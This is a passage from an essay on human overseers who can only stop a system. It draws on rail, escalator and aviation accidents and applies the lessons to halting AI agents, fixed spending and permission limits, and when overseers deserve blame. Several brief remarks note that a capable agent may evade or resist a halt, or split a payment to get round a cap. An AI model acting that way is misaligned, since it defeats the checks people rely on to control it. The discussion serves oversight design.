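These figures assume that overseers care as much about other people's losses as about their own punishment. An overseer who cares only a tenth as much about other people's losses, and faces the smaller penalty, would wait until harm was about 29% likely. Blame for missed stops encourages overseers to stop sooner, but they may see dozens of false alarms before the first real fault, so they learn from being punished for false stops.

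### The conductor at Eschede

On 3 June 1998, a steel wheel rim broke on the first carriage of a German high-speed train. The train ran on for about 6 km, according to DW's *Germany recalls the Eschede train disaster* (2018). That distance takes 108 seconds at 200 km/h, the speed at which the train derailed. Deutschlandmuseum's *The Eschede train disaster* describes how the loose rim drilled into the carriage floor and damaged a set of points near the village of Eschede. The train derailed and brought down a road bridge, and 101 people died.

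A passenger in the first carriage saw metal come up through an armrest between his wife and son. He led them out and found a conductor two carriages back. By the passenger's account, the conductor said that company rules required him to inspect the damage before pulling the emergency brake. They took about a minute to walk to the first carriage, and the train crashed just before the passenger could show him the damage.

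If the walk did take a minute, the train was about 3.3 km from the points when the conductor set off. A train slowing by 1 m/s² needs about 1.5 km to stop from 200 km/h, so at that moment he could probably still have stopped it before the damaged wheel reached the points. By the end of the walk he could not.

Inspecting first is sensible when someone reports an odd noise, because most odd noises are harmless and a look takes little time. But an inspection is only useful if it could change the decision, and it's hard to imagine anything the conductor could have seen that would have made it safe to continue at 200 km/h with metal sticking through the floor. The delay also reduced *q*, the chance that a stop would work, from close to 1 to almost 0. A better rule would have listed the kinds of report that require braking at once.

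### A dozen riders and one button

The disadvantages of stopping can't explain why no rider stopped the escalator in the accident near Boston in February 2026. Stopping an escalator before five in the morning has almost no disadvantages, so even a tiny chance of serious injury would have justified pressing the button.

Published figures differ slightly. Cambridge Day, citing the television station NBC10 Boston, reports that more than a dozen riders passed the trapped man in 20 minutes. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 passed before someone called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, and that the family wants to know why staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. Perez reports that the man fell shortly before 5 a.m. and that the escalator was stopped at 5:21.

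The riders may have missed the button, thought that only staff could use it, or misread the man's condition. A local resident told Cambridge Day that the passers-by seemed to be in "deep confusion" about what to do. The two who pulled at him had evidently decided that he needed help, so they probably left the machine running because they didn't think of stopping it. After the second accident, in July, a transit authority spokesperson said that "any member of the public can stop an escalator", according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026).

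People may find it easier to decide to stop a system when doing so is their assigned duty. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a passenger with a pushcart who fell backwards on an escalator. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. One case proves little, but the manager knew where the control was and that using it was part of the job.

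### Landings that pilots should have broken off

Aviation has the best statistics on unused stops. If an approach is unstable, airlines require pilots to break off the landing, climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. An approach is unstable when the aircraft's speed, height, rate of descent, configuration or alignment is outside set limits. Unlike stop-only overseers, pilots can also correct the approach and land.

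Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The report itself, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), cites earlier work by Burin, Klinect and Pursey that put the share at 3% to 5%. Organisations that track their own flights privately gave Blajev and Curtis similar figures, except for a couple of airlines that reported go-around rates close to 100%. The share also depends on what counts as unstable. One American monitoring programme counts an approach as unstable only if it exceeds more than two limits, while most airlines require a go-around after one.

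Fear of punishment does not seem to be the main reason. Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project. Only 3% to 7%, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches. Pilots also rated company pressure to land as a weak influence.

The pilots who continued mostly thought the danger was small. The researchers took pilots who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing, and randomly assigned each one to recall one of the two. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, those recalling a go-around averaged 4.20 and those recalling a landing averaged 2.36. Memory may exaggerate the gap, since an approach that ended safely probably seems less dangerous afterwards. But those recalling a landing also tended to agree that they should not have landed.

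Experience makes this worse. Pilots in a Flight Safety Foundation discussion pointed out that each safe landing from an unstable approach reinforces the decision to continue. If each warning carried exactly a 0.4% chance of harm, the threshold given earlier, someone who ignored 100 warnings would have a 67% chance of never seeing any harm. A person who saw none could reasonably conclude from their own career that the warnings meant nothing.

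Some of the pilots may have been right to land. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis accept that a go-around makes sense only when continuing is riskier. Their estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents is also doubtful. They appear to have multiplied 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83%, which they describe as the share of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) that a go-around could have avoided. But by their figures, runway excursions are only 33% of accidents, so multiplying by 83% would give about 27%. The 54% estimate therefore depends on a separate analysis they cite, which found that more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents were preventable by going around.

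### When the stop does the damage

The cost of a stop is higher if the stop itself can hurt people. If one stop in 1,000 caused a harm as large as the one it was meant to prevent, the average cost of a stop in the earlier example would rise from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold for stopping would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. The risk of such harm depends on where the system halts and what happens next.

On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train carrying crude oil in 72 tank cars on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left it unattended. He had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on the locomotives' air brakes, which needed a running engine to maintain their pressure. That engine caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and nobody started another. The air leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about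 65 mph (105 km/h), and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the burning engine was sensible, but the train was safe only while something kept pumping air to its brakes, and it stayed in place for only about an hour. A safe state has to last without power or supervision until somebody competent arrives.

Two incidents on the London Underground went wrong much faster. In August 2013, passengers on a train leaving Holland Park station noticed smoke and a burning smell and used the emergency alarms. The train stopped partly in the tunnel, and its doors stayed closed for about four minutes. By the time they opened, around 13 passengers had climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages. At Clapham Common in May 2023, passengers again used the alarms because of smoke as their train was leaving. Around 100 of the roughly 500 people on board got out before staff opened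 the doors, some by smashing windows.

Using the alarm was reasonable in both cases, and stopping beside a platform was much better than stopping deep in a tunnel. The passengers became more frightened because they were shut in with the smoke and heard too little from staff. Whoever pulled the alarm could stop the train but depended on somebody else to open its doors.

### Immediate and controlled stops

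Engineers who design machines choose in advance how a stop will proceed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once. This is an immediate stop.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. This is a controlled stop.
- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

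An emergency stop must be either category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which uses power to stop the machine and then cuts it. Category 0 is simpler and works even if the machine's controls have failed, but it isn't always quicker. A heavy spinning drum may coast for a long time after losing power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. EU machinery law does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

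The operator presses the same button for either kind of stop. This suits overseers who can only stop the system, since they may have only seconds to act and may not know which kind of stop is safer.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

Killing a software agent's process is equivalent to an immediate stop. A controlled stop would finish or undo the agent's current change, cancel its scheduled tasks, halt its helpers and then withdraw its access to other systems. A pause that leaves its memory and access intact resembles category 2.

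Stopping an agent is unlikely to leave things in a safe state if it has been working in several places. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer accounts to a new billing system, and an overseer halts it after 6,000. Some customers may now have an account in both systems and receive two bills, while the customer whose account was being moved may have no account in either. Databases can group changes into transactions, so that either all take effect or none do, but a transaction in one database can't undo an email the agent has sent or an order it has placed on a supplier's website.

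Stopping an agent doesn't stop everything it has started. A job that the agent scheduled for 3 a.m. will still run, because the computer's scheduler starts it without the agent. Helper agents that it launched may continue with their parts of the task, and some may be programmed to retry when they get no answer. Messages that people have already read can't be recalled, and a customer who has received a mistaken refund offer may already be relying on it.

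An overseer who can only stop an agent can't repair the problems that stopping it causes. Somebody else has to reconcile the accounts, cancel the jobs, find the helpers and write the corrections. If nobody is available, halting the agent halfway could be worse than letting it finish, at least when the fault is minor. The harm a stop would do also changes from moment to moment, and an overseer watching a stream of commands usually can't tell whether the agent is between accounts or partway through one.

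A controlled stop takes time and may rely on the system that has gone wrong. Perez warns that a capable agent may evade or resist attempts to halt it. Separate software should therefore carry out the shutdown and cut the system off immediately if the controlled stop has not finished within a few seconds.

Losses that build up slowly are another problem for an overseer who judges one action at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Much of a loss like this can come from sales that each lose only a few dollars, too little to justify shutting down the machine. The overseer should compare the cost of a stop with the total loss from letting the agent continue, and displaying a running total of losses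 would make that much easier.

### Making it easier to stop

One remedy is a no-blame rule, which protects overseers from discipline for stops made in good faith. In the earlier example, removing a penalty of ten times the cost of a stop lowers the overseer's threshold for stopping from 4.2% to 0.4%. But pilots rarely report reprimands for going around, and most still land when they should go around. A no-blame rule will probably change little where punishment is already rare.

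Managers can also follow up when people fail to stop. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for go-arounds and investigate every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishing the crew. They think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective single measure. A few airlines claimed nearly full compliance, which suggests that pilots' behaviour can change, but they gave their figures off the record, and the report doesn't explain how they achieved this.

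A fixed rule about when to stop spares overseers a difficult judgement, as long as they believe in the rule. Many surveyed pilots did not believe in theirs. Guidelines typically require an approach in cloud to be stable by 1,000 feet, but the pilots thought they could still correct their speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. Blajev and Curtis suggest keeping the rules mostly fixed but allowing some exceptions that the crew agree on beforehand. That seems reasonable for pilots, who can judge the conditions, but riskier for an overseer who has never done the system's job.

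Graded stops reduce the real cost of stopping. If a pause costs a tenth as much as a full stop and prevents the harm 40% of the time instead of 50%, the threshold falls from 0.4% to 0.05%, so the overseer can act on a much weaker suspicion. An agent's controls could, for example, block payments and outgoing messages while it continues to read and draft. But the overseer has to choose between the grades, which takes time. Participants in Marinakos's train simulator may have stopped later because they had to decide how hard to brake. Two grades are probably enough, and the full stop should need no preliminary step.

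People also hesitate less to stop a system when they know that a tested restart procedure can get work going again in five minutes. The procedure should specify who checks the halted system, what they check and who may restart it. It also helps prevent a stopped system from restarting before it is safe. At Fort Totten, the automatic train had already stopped safely behind the train ahead when the faulty system commanded it to accelerate. Machine safety standards address a similar risk by requiring that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine.

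A case from June 2026 illustrates both the disruption a crude stop can cause and the value of a careful restart. Perez recounts that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI and found that none fully specified what a stop must preserve or when a system may resume.

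Graded stops and tested restarts look the most promising of these remedies for AI agents, because they reduce both the damage a stop does and the overseer's reluctance to order one. They also take the most work, because someone has to rehearse halting the agent at awkward moments, such as halfway through the 10,000 accounts, and check what is still running an hour later.

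## Automatic train protection and the work left to the human

A train protection system can apply the brakes without anyone noticing a danger or weighing it against a delay, because engineers decided years earlier which conditions should trigger a stop. This avoids most of the weaknesses of human overseers, but only for a short list of dangers. People on the train or in the control centre still have to deal with the rest.

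### From a metal arm to a braking curve

The oldest form of automatic train protection is a mechanical arm beside the track that stands up while a signal is red. If a train passes the signal, the arm strikes a lever that opens the train's brake pipe, and the emergency brakes come on. Some lines in London and New York still use these train stops. The arm acts only after the train has passed the signal, so the railway must keep enough track clear beyond the signal for the train to stop.

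Britain's main lines mostly use an electronic successor, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) describes how it works. A pair of transmitters lies between the rails at the signal and is active while the signal is red. Any train that crosses them brakes, whatever its speed. A second pair, usually 15 to 450 m before the signal, checks the train's speed. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time is up, it brakes. For transmitters a distance *s* apart and a timer set to *T*, the trigger speed is

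$$v = \frac{s}{T}$$

With transmitters 20 m apart and a one-second timer, a train travelling faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h) would brake.

The designers assumed 180 m of clear track beyond the signal and emergency braking at 12% of gravity, about 1.2 m/s². At that rate, a train can stop within 180 m only from about 74 km/h or less. From 75 mph (121 km/h) it needs about 480 m, so it has to start braking about 300 m before the signal. The standard layout can't guarantee a stop from above 75 mph, but about 100 high-risk sites have an extra speed check farther from the signal, which raises that limit to about 105 mph (169 km/h).

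TPWS checks speed only at fixed points. If a driver passes the speed check slowly and then accelerates towards the red signal, nothing intervenes until the train reaches the signal. ETCS and its American counterpart, Positive Train Control (PTC), avoid this problem by supervising the train's speed continuously. They use the braking-distance condition given earlier, but measure the distance to the point where the train must stop instead of to a visible obstacle. If the brakes take two seconds to take effect and then slow the train at 1 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 154 km/h at 1,000 m from that point and 65 km/h at 200 m.

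PTC's calculation also includes the train's weight, the slope of the track and any temporary speed limits, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). The equipment first warns the engineer (the American term for a train driver), then brakes the train if the engineer doesn't respond in time. The engineer can't release the brakes until the train has stopped.

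### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Chatsworth

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train bound for London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver had missed two caution signals. The train carried two systems that might have prevented the collision, but the Automatic Warning System was faulty and switched off, and so was a trial version of automatic train protection. Professor John Uff's inquiry blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised the poor maintenance and the rules that had let the train run without its warning system.

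Two years later, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove, on the same line. The driver who passed the red signal had qualified about two weeks earlier, and Lord Cullen's inquiry found his training inadequate. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The operator had rejected automatic train protection because the expected benefits did not justify the cost.

TPWS already existed by then. British Rail had decided in 1994 not to fit full protection across the network, and engineers had developed TPWS as a cheaper alternative. After Ladbroke Grove, the railway installed it faster and more widely. The original plan covered about 20% of signals, but the railway eventually fitted about 13,000, or 42%, at a total cost of roughly £560 million. Regulations made in 1999 also prohibit anyone from running a train unless a protection system is in service on both the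 train and the line, according to *Train protection systems*, guidance from Britain's rail regulator, ORR. The words "in service" matter because at Southall the equipment was on the train but switched off.

A joint inquiry by Uff and Cullen recommended TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years, according to ORR (2025). But RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, expects the move to ETCS to take 30 years or more (*Train Protection Strategy*, 2024).

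The American law followed a collision at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008. A commuter train passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The engineer was texting on duty, according to *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024). The official investigation listed the lack of PTC as a contributing factor. In October 2008, Congress made PTC compulsory on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous freight. Railroads had it running on all 57,536 required route miles (about 92,600 km) by the end of 2020, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's overview, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

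All three drivers failed to act on a red signal. One was inattentive, one probably misread the signal in low sunlight, and one was using a phone. A train stop works the same way in each case because it responds to the train's position.

### How much safer Britain's trains became

The British railway calls running past a red signal without permission a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD. By June 2009, the risk from SPADs had fallen to 11.8% of its March 2001 level, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group. Analysts estimate this risk by scoring each SPAD on how likely the train was to reach a point where it could collide or derail, and how bad the accident would have been. The group credits the fall to the combination of TPWS, an industry campaign against SPADs, and the withdrawal of Mark 1 carriages, an old design that protected passengers poorly in a crash.

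The number of SPADs also fell, from 674 a year shortly before Ladbroke Grove to 277 in the year to June 2009 (a 59% drop). TPWS can explain only part of that drop, because it mainly stops trains after they have passed the signal. Dividing the remaining share of risk by the remaining share of SPADs suggests that the average SPAD in 2009 was about 29% as dangerous as before. TPWS probably caused much of this improvement, though the newer carriages helped too. The calculation is rough because the starting dates for the risk and SPAD figures are almost two years apart.

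Two other estimates help to separate the effect of TPWS from that of other measures. *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy* estimates that TPWS and other measures together cut SPAD risk by 90%. RSSB estimates that TPWS cut the risk from SPADs, speeding and collisions with buffer stops by 60%. If both figures applied to the same risk, TPWS would have left 40% of it, and the other measures would have cut that remainder by three-quarters. The two estimates cover slightly different risks, but they suggest that the other measures mattered at least as much as TPWS.

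Drivers still pass red signals, with 291 SPADs in 2014 and 288 in the financial year 2023/24. TPWS has made these mistakes much less dangerous, but safety still depends on good driving, especially at the roughly 17,000 signals on plain track, most of which don't have TPWS.

### Drivers who reset the brakes

Automatic braking can also fail because of what the driver does next. In the early years of TPWS, some drivers passed a red signal, felt the brakes come on, pressed the reset button and drove on without the signaller's permission. The brakes release 60 seconds after they come on if the driver has pressed the button. On older panels, the same light flashes whether the train has passed a red signal, approached one too fast, or braked because the driver was slow to cancel the warning horn, so a driver could mistake a serious error for a trivial one. The Train Protection Strategy Group called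 for clearer indicator lights on new trains.

In March 2003 a minister told Parliament that drivers could not switch TPWS off (Hansard, 2003). But the group describes switches for isolating the equipment, and says a driver could cancel its braking by turning the desk off and on again.

False stops may have made resets more likely. TPWS unnecessarily braked trains approaching sharp speed restrictions about 59 times a month in 2004 and 2005. This fell to 36 a month by 2012 to 2014, as drivers learned where it happened and slowed down earlier. The group worried that drivers who had seen many needless stops would take the next one less seriously. American railroads have a similar problem. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) warn that PTC can seriously disrupt operations when it stops or slows trains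 unnecessarily.

Even so, the equipment is far more dependable than a person at the job it was built to do. The British risk model assumes that TPWS fails 2% of the time when needed, a figure that includes some resets and other driver errors. In Marinakos's simulator, people using the autopilot caught only 81% of equipment faults, although their task was different.

### What American regulators report

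PTC's effect is harder to measure. The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that PTC could have prevented, or about three a year. With so few accidents, it would take many years of data to show how well PTC works. Main-line collisions also fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, before railroads finished installing PTC, according to *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (2021). Comparing today's railways with those of the 1970s would therefore credit PTC with decades of other improvements.

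Railroads must tell the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) how often PTC intervened and could reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. FRA's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains this requirement but gives no totals. Such counts could easily be too high, because the railroad has to guess whether the engineer would have braked a few seconds later.

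Rad and colleagues examined 10,598 accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2022, of which 232 happened with PTC in effect. Human error caused a smaller share of those 232 than of the rest, and mechanical and electrical failures caused a larger share. This is weak evidence that PTC works. If PTC prevented some human errors and changed nothing else, the share of mechanical failures would rise even though their number stayed the same. But many human errors happen in rail yards, where PTC is usually not in use, so the two groups probably differ for other reasons too. Rad and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

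### Dangers outside the equipment's reach

RSSB defines train protection as guarding against a train going "too far or too fast". PTC is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through points left in the wrong position. None of these four tasks covers a person on the track. Road crossings and trespassing accounted for 29% of incidents in Eno Center for Transportation's *Safer Railroading* (2021), and total railroad deaths had risen by 31% since 2012, even as railroads were installing PTC.

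A driver can sound the horn, brake to soften the impact and call for help. The tests with cubes on the track showed that at high speed this often isn't enough to prevent a collision. The driver can help most when the train is moving slowly, but at low speed the equipment can create a new problem.

American crews must sometimes run at restricted speed, which means slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, and never above 20 mph (32 km/h). In this mode PTC typically enforces only the upper limit. It does not detect standing trains or points in the wrong position. FRA's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions since February 2024 that appear to have involved failures to follow these rules, and warns that some crews rely on the limit PTC enforces instead of judging a safe speed themselves. Five of the seven trains were going no faster than 20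 mph at impact, so enforcing the limit would not have prevented those collisions. The investigations were still preliminary, and excessive reliance on PTC was only one of several factors. Still, crews can easily assume that any speed PTC allows is safe.

Protection also depends on correct data. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017, a signalling computer restarted without its temporary speed restrictions, so it stopped sending them to trains. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. The equipment did not brake because it had no record of the limit. The fault was discovered when a driver reported incorrect information on the cab display. A person can catch this sort of fault if they know what the display should show. NASA studied confidential reports of close calls involving PTC and identified four areas that needed further investigation,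 one of which was keeping the system and the crew's paperwork in agreement.

If the track equipment fails to detect a train, as at Fort Totten, automatic protection can send another train towards it. On slippery rails, the equipment may trigger braking in time but the wheels slide. RSSB says that poor grip contributed to collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024. Drivers can partly compensate by braking earlier when they expect slippery rails.

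People matter most when the protection breaks down. PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023 because of faults outside the train, according to FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). The agency proposed letting trains run under certain speed limits for 24 hours after a widespread failure, and then only at restricted speed. In Britain, a driver who has fully isolated TPWS may generally go no faster than 40 mph (64 km/h) until a second competent person joins them in the cab. Because a person is a poor substitute for the equipment, both approaches call for lower speeds or a second person in the cab.

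### Metros with nobody on board

If an attendant added much safety, metros that run without one should have worse safety records. They have had some serious accidents. In Osaka in 1993, an unattended train failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused a train to set off backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. An alert driver might have stopped either train, although the one in Yokohama travelled only about 25 m.

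Having a person in control doesn't guarantee safety either. The train that killed nine people at Fort Totten had an operator in the cab. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train collided with an empty one, injuring more than 200 people. The automatic train was working normally, and the collision happened because a driver was moving the empty one manually on a line built to run without drivers.

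These cases can't show which arrangement is safer, because unattended lines tend to be newer, with no road crossings and often with doors along the platform edge that keep people off the track. Comparing a line before and after conversion may not help either. When Paris converted its Line 1 to unattended trains, it also installed platform doors, so any fall in accidents could be due to the doors.

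Serious accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison of attended and unattended metros. Suppose attended metros have one fatal collision per billion train-kilometres. An unattended network would need to run about three billion train-kilometres without a fatal collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. With 100 trains each covering 100,000 km a year, that would take 300 years.

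Unattended metros show that a railway built for the purpose can run for years without anyone on the train watching the track. Engineers replaced the driver's lookout with barriers, sensors and remote staff. A European survey of 519 people, published in the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, found strong acceptance of automatic trains with staff on board, but much less of trains without any.

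### Fixed limits for AI agents

An AI agent can have similar protection. Permissions determine which files and accounts it can reach, much as a signal determines how far a train may go, and a spending cap works like a speed limit. Separate software can halt the agent, for instance when it tries to delete more than 100 records in a minute. None of these limits depends on a person paying attention, and all can act before the agent's next action takes effect.

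Automatic train protection systems work only for dangers that someone can define in advance. A train moves along a track, so monitoring its distance and speed covers a large share of the ways it can cause an accident. An AI agent that writes emails, changes software and negotiates with customers can do harm in far more ways, many of which look like ordinary work.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes at a loss, which a minimum price would have prevented. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule against. Anthropic later improved the system, and it did much better in the company's own offices but lost money again at the Wall Street Journal. The tests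 at Anthropic had not revealed all the errors that would appear elsewhere.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to every unforeseen error. A train stop works even if nobody predicted that a driver would be texting, because it responds to the train's position. Similarly, a $200 cap limits the loss whether the agent misreads a price, believes a dishonest customer or makes a mistake nobody has seen before. Designers don't need to foresee the cause if they can specify the harmful result and measure it in time.

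A limit can't stop an error whose result looks normal. An agent with permission to edit a contract may change the wrong clause, and one with permission to answer customers may give them false information. Tighter permissions would prevent some of these errors but would also prevent useful work. Agents may also find ways around a limit, such as splitting one large payment into several small ones, whereas a train can't leave its track to avoid a signal.

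Safety therefore depends heavily on the share of dangers that designers can specify. Suppose that automatic limits stop 98% of the dangers they cover, and that an overseer stops 27% of the rest, as in the invented example at the beginning. If the limits cover 80% of dangers, the two together stop about 84%. If the limits cover only 30%, the two together stop about 48%. That figure could be lower still, because the errors left to the overseer are the hardest to define and probably also the hardest to recognise.

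## When an overseer can fairly be blamed

Automatic limits don't prevent every danger, so some are left to a human overseer, who will sometimes fail to stop the system. "Responsible" has several meanings, and an overseer can be responsible for that failure in one sense but not in another.

### Causing harm, having a duty and deserving blame

The guard on the train that overturned at Waterfall could have applied the emergency brake, but did not. He had role responsibility, because protecting the train was part of his job. He probably had some causal responsibility too, since braking early enough would have prevented the accident. Neither settles his moral responsibility (whether he deserves blame) or his legal responsibility (whether a court could punish him or make him pay).

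A person who fails to act can very easily be causally responsible for the outcome. Every rider who walked past the trapped man near Boston could have stopped the escalator, so each one's inaction contributed to his death in much the same way. An employee whose job is to watch the escalator has a duty that the riders lack, although the riders may still have a general moral duty to help someone in danger.

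Deserving blame is also different from being useful to punish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly all philosophers who study what a person must know to be blameworthy treat blame as a response to what the person did, not as a way of getting good results. Sacking an overseer who did nothing wrong might make other overseers more careful, but it would still be unfair.

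### The argument for blame

The case against an overseer looks simple:

1. The overseer accepted a duty to watch the system and stop it if it became dangerous.
2. The overseer could have stopped it.
3. The overseer did not stop it.
4. Therefore, the overseer is to blame for the harm.

A duty binds someone only if they can carry it out, and nobody can watch a machine for a whole shift without a lapse. If an overseer has only a 1% chance of lapsing in each minute, independent of the others, the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a lapse is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%. Although the overseer could have paid attention in any particular minute, they could not have done so for the whole shift. An overseer can therefore sensibly accept only a duty to make a reasonable effort. Accepting the job is also weaker grounds for blame if the employer knew how unreliable this kind of watching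 is and the recruit did not.

An overseer can fairly be blamed for a harm only if they could have prevented it, given what they could see and when they could see it. Having a working stop button within reach is not enough. Investigators can easily misjudge this afterwards, because they know where the fault was and when it began. The operator at Fort Totten apparently pressed the emergency brake, but by then it could no longer prevent the collision.

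An overseer who doesn't stop a system before it causes harm may still have made the right decision. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above 0.4%. An overseer who correctly puts the chance at 0.1% should let the system run, and about one in 1,000 such decisions will end in harm. That decision will look reckless because everyone will see the harm.

Even when the overseer should have stopped the system, one miss is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that careful overseers miss 20% of faults, careless ones miss 60%, and 10% of overseers are careless. After a miss, the chance that the overseer was careless is

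$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%$$

With these invented numbers, three out of four overseers who missed a fault were being careful. To blame an overseer fairly, an employer therefore needs evidence of how the overseer behaved, such as phone records or video from the control room.

### What an overseer needs in order to be responsible

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks. The last column of the table applies them to an overseer who can only stop the system.

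| Condition | What the person needs | Usual position of a stop-only overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that can prevent the harm | Has one blunt action, which works only while there is time |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and know what to do about it | Often lacks it, because faults show late and watching gives little practice |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Often loses it through boredom or tiredness |
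| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk while giving other interests their due | Usually has it, though punishment for false stops can weaken it |

An overseer with a stop button may still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to let the person make a difference. Even a working control may be useless, they add, if it is available only for a split second. Their example of lost self-control is close to stop-only oversight. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person can't help thinking about something else. They do not count acting by reflex as a loss of self-control, so if a factory robot is about to injure someone and the overseer slams the stop button without thinking, they still treat that as a decision.

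They argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and that one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. Someone who could stop the system and knows that they should, but spitefully lets it run, is therefore responsible but ineffective. An overseer who lacks any of the first three conditions is also ineffective, but isn't to blame. If this is right, an employer who creates a job in which nobody can stay attentive gives the overseer an excuse.

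The excuse may be only partial. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and a drowsy overseer has more self-control than a sleeping one, so it seems reasonable for blame to vary too. They warn against using their account as a blueprint for the law.

### Failing to notice

An overseer whose mind wanders doesn't decide to neglect the job, and philosophers disagree about whether people can deserve blame for something they never decided to do. In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas discuss Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to the office but starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes past the shop. They hold that Randy is to blame because he was able to keep track of his errand and it was reasonable to expect him to.

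The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several similar views on which a person can be to blame for not noticing something if they had the capacity to notice it, had a fair opportunity to use that capacity, and fell below a reasonable standard. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that people can't deliberately bring back their attention if they don't know it has wandered, so expecting them to do so is expecting them to be lucky. Levy and some others think a person is to blame only if their failure traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong. They accept that this would overturn most everyday judgements of blame.

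Even if Murray and Vargas are right about Randy, an overseer has a much better excuse. Randy had to remember one errand, and his usual route took him past the shop. An overseer may wait weeks for a fault that comes without warning. A reasonable standard for overseers therefore has to allow for many lapses.

Fernando Rudy-Hiller, a philosopher also discussed in the encyclopedia, adds that to be blamed for a lapse, people must know they are at risk of it and know how to prevent it. This seems right for overseers. It is fairer to blame an overseer who carries on without asking for help if their employer has taught them to recognise when their attention is fading and given them a way to call for relief.

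### Tracing a lapse to an earlier choice

A sleeping overseer has no self-control, whether they fell asleep after a night out or because of an illness. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what happened earlier, which philosophers call tracing.

The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. In Fischer and Tognazzini's *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and hits a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He couldn't avoid the pedestrian at that moment, but he is still to blame because he chose to get drunk. Tracing requires that the person controlled the earlier choice and could reasonably have been expected to know what it might lead to.

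An overseer who picks up a phone, or hides how tired they are at the start of a shift, usually meets both requirements. The engineer who fell asleep at Spuyten Duyvil probably did not, at least regarding his sleep apnea, because nobody had diagnosed it. To meet them, he would have needed some other warning, such as having nodded off at work before.

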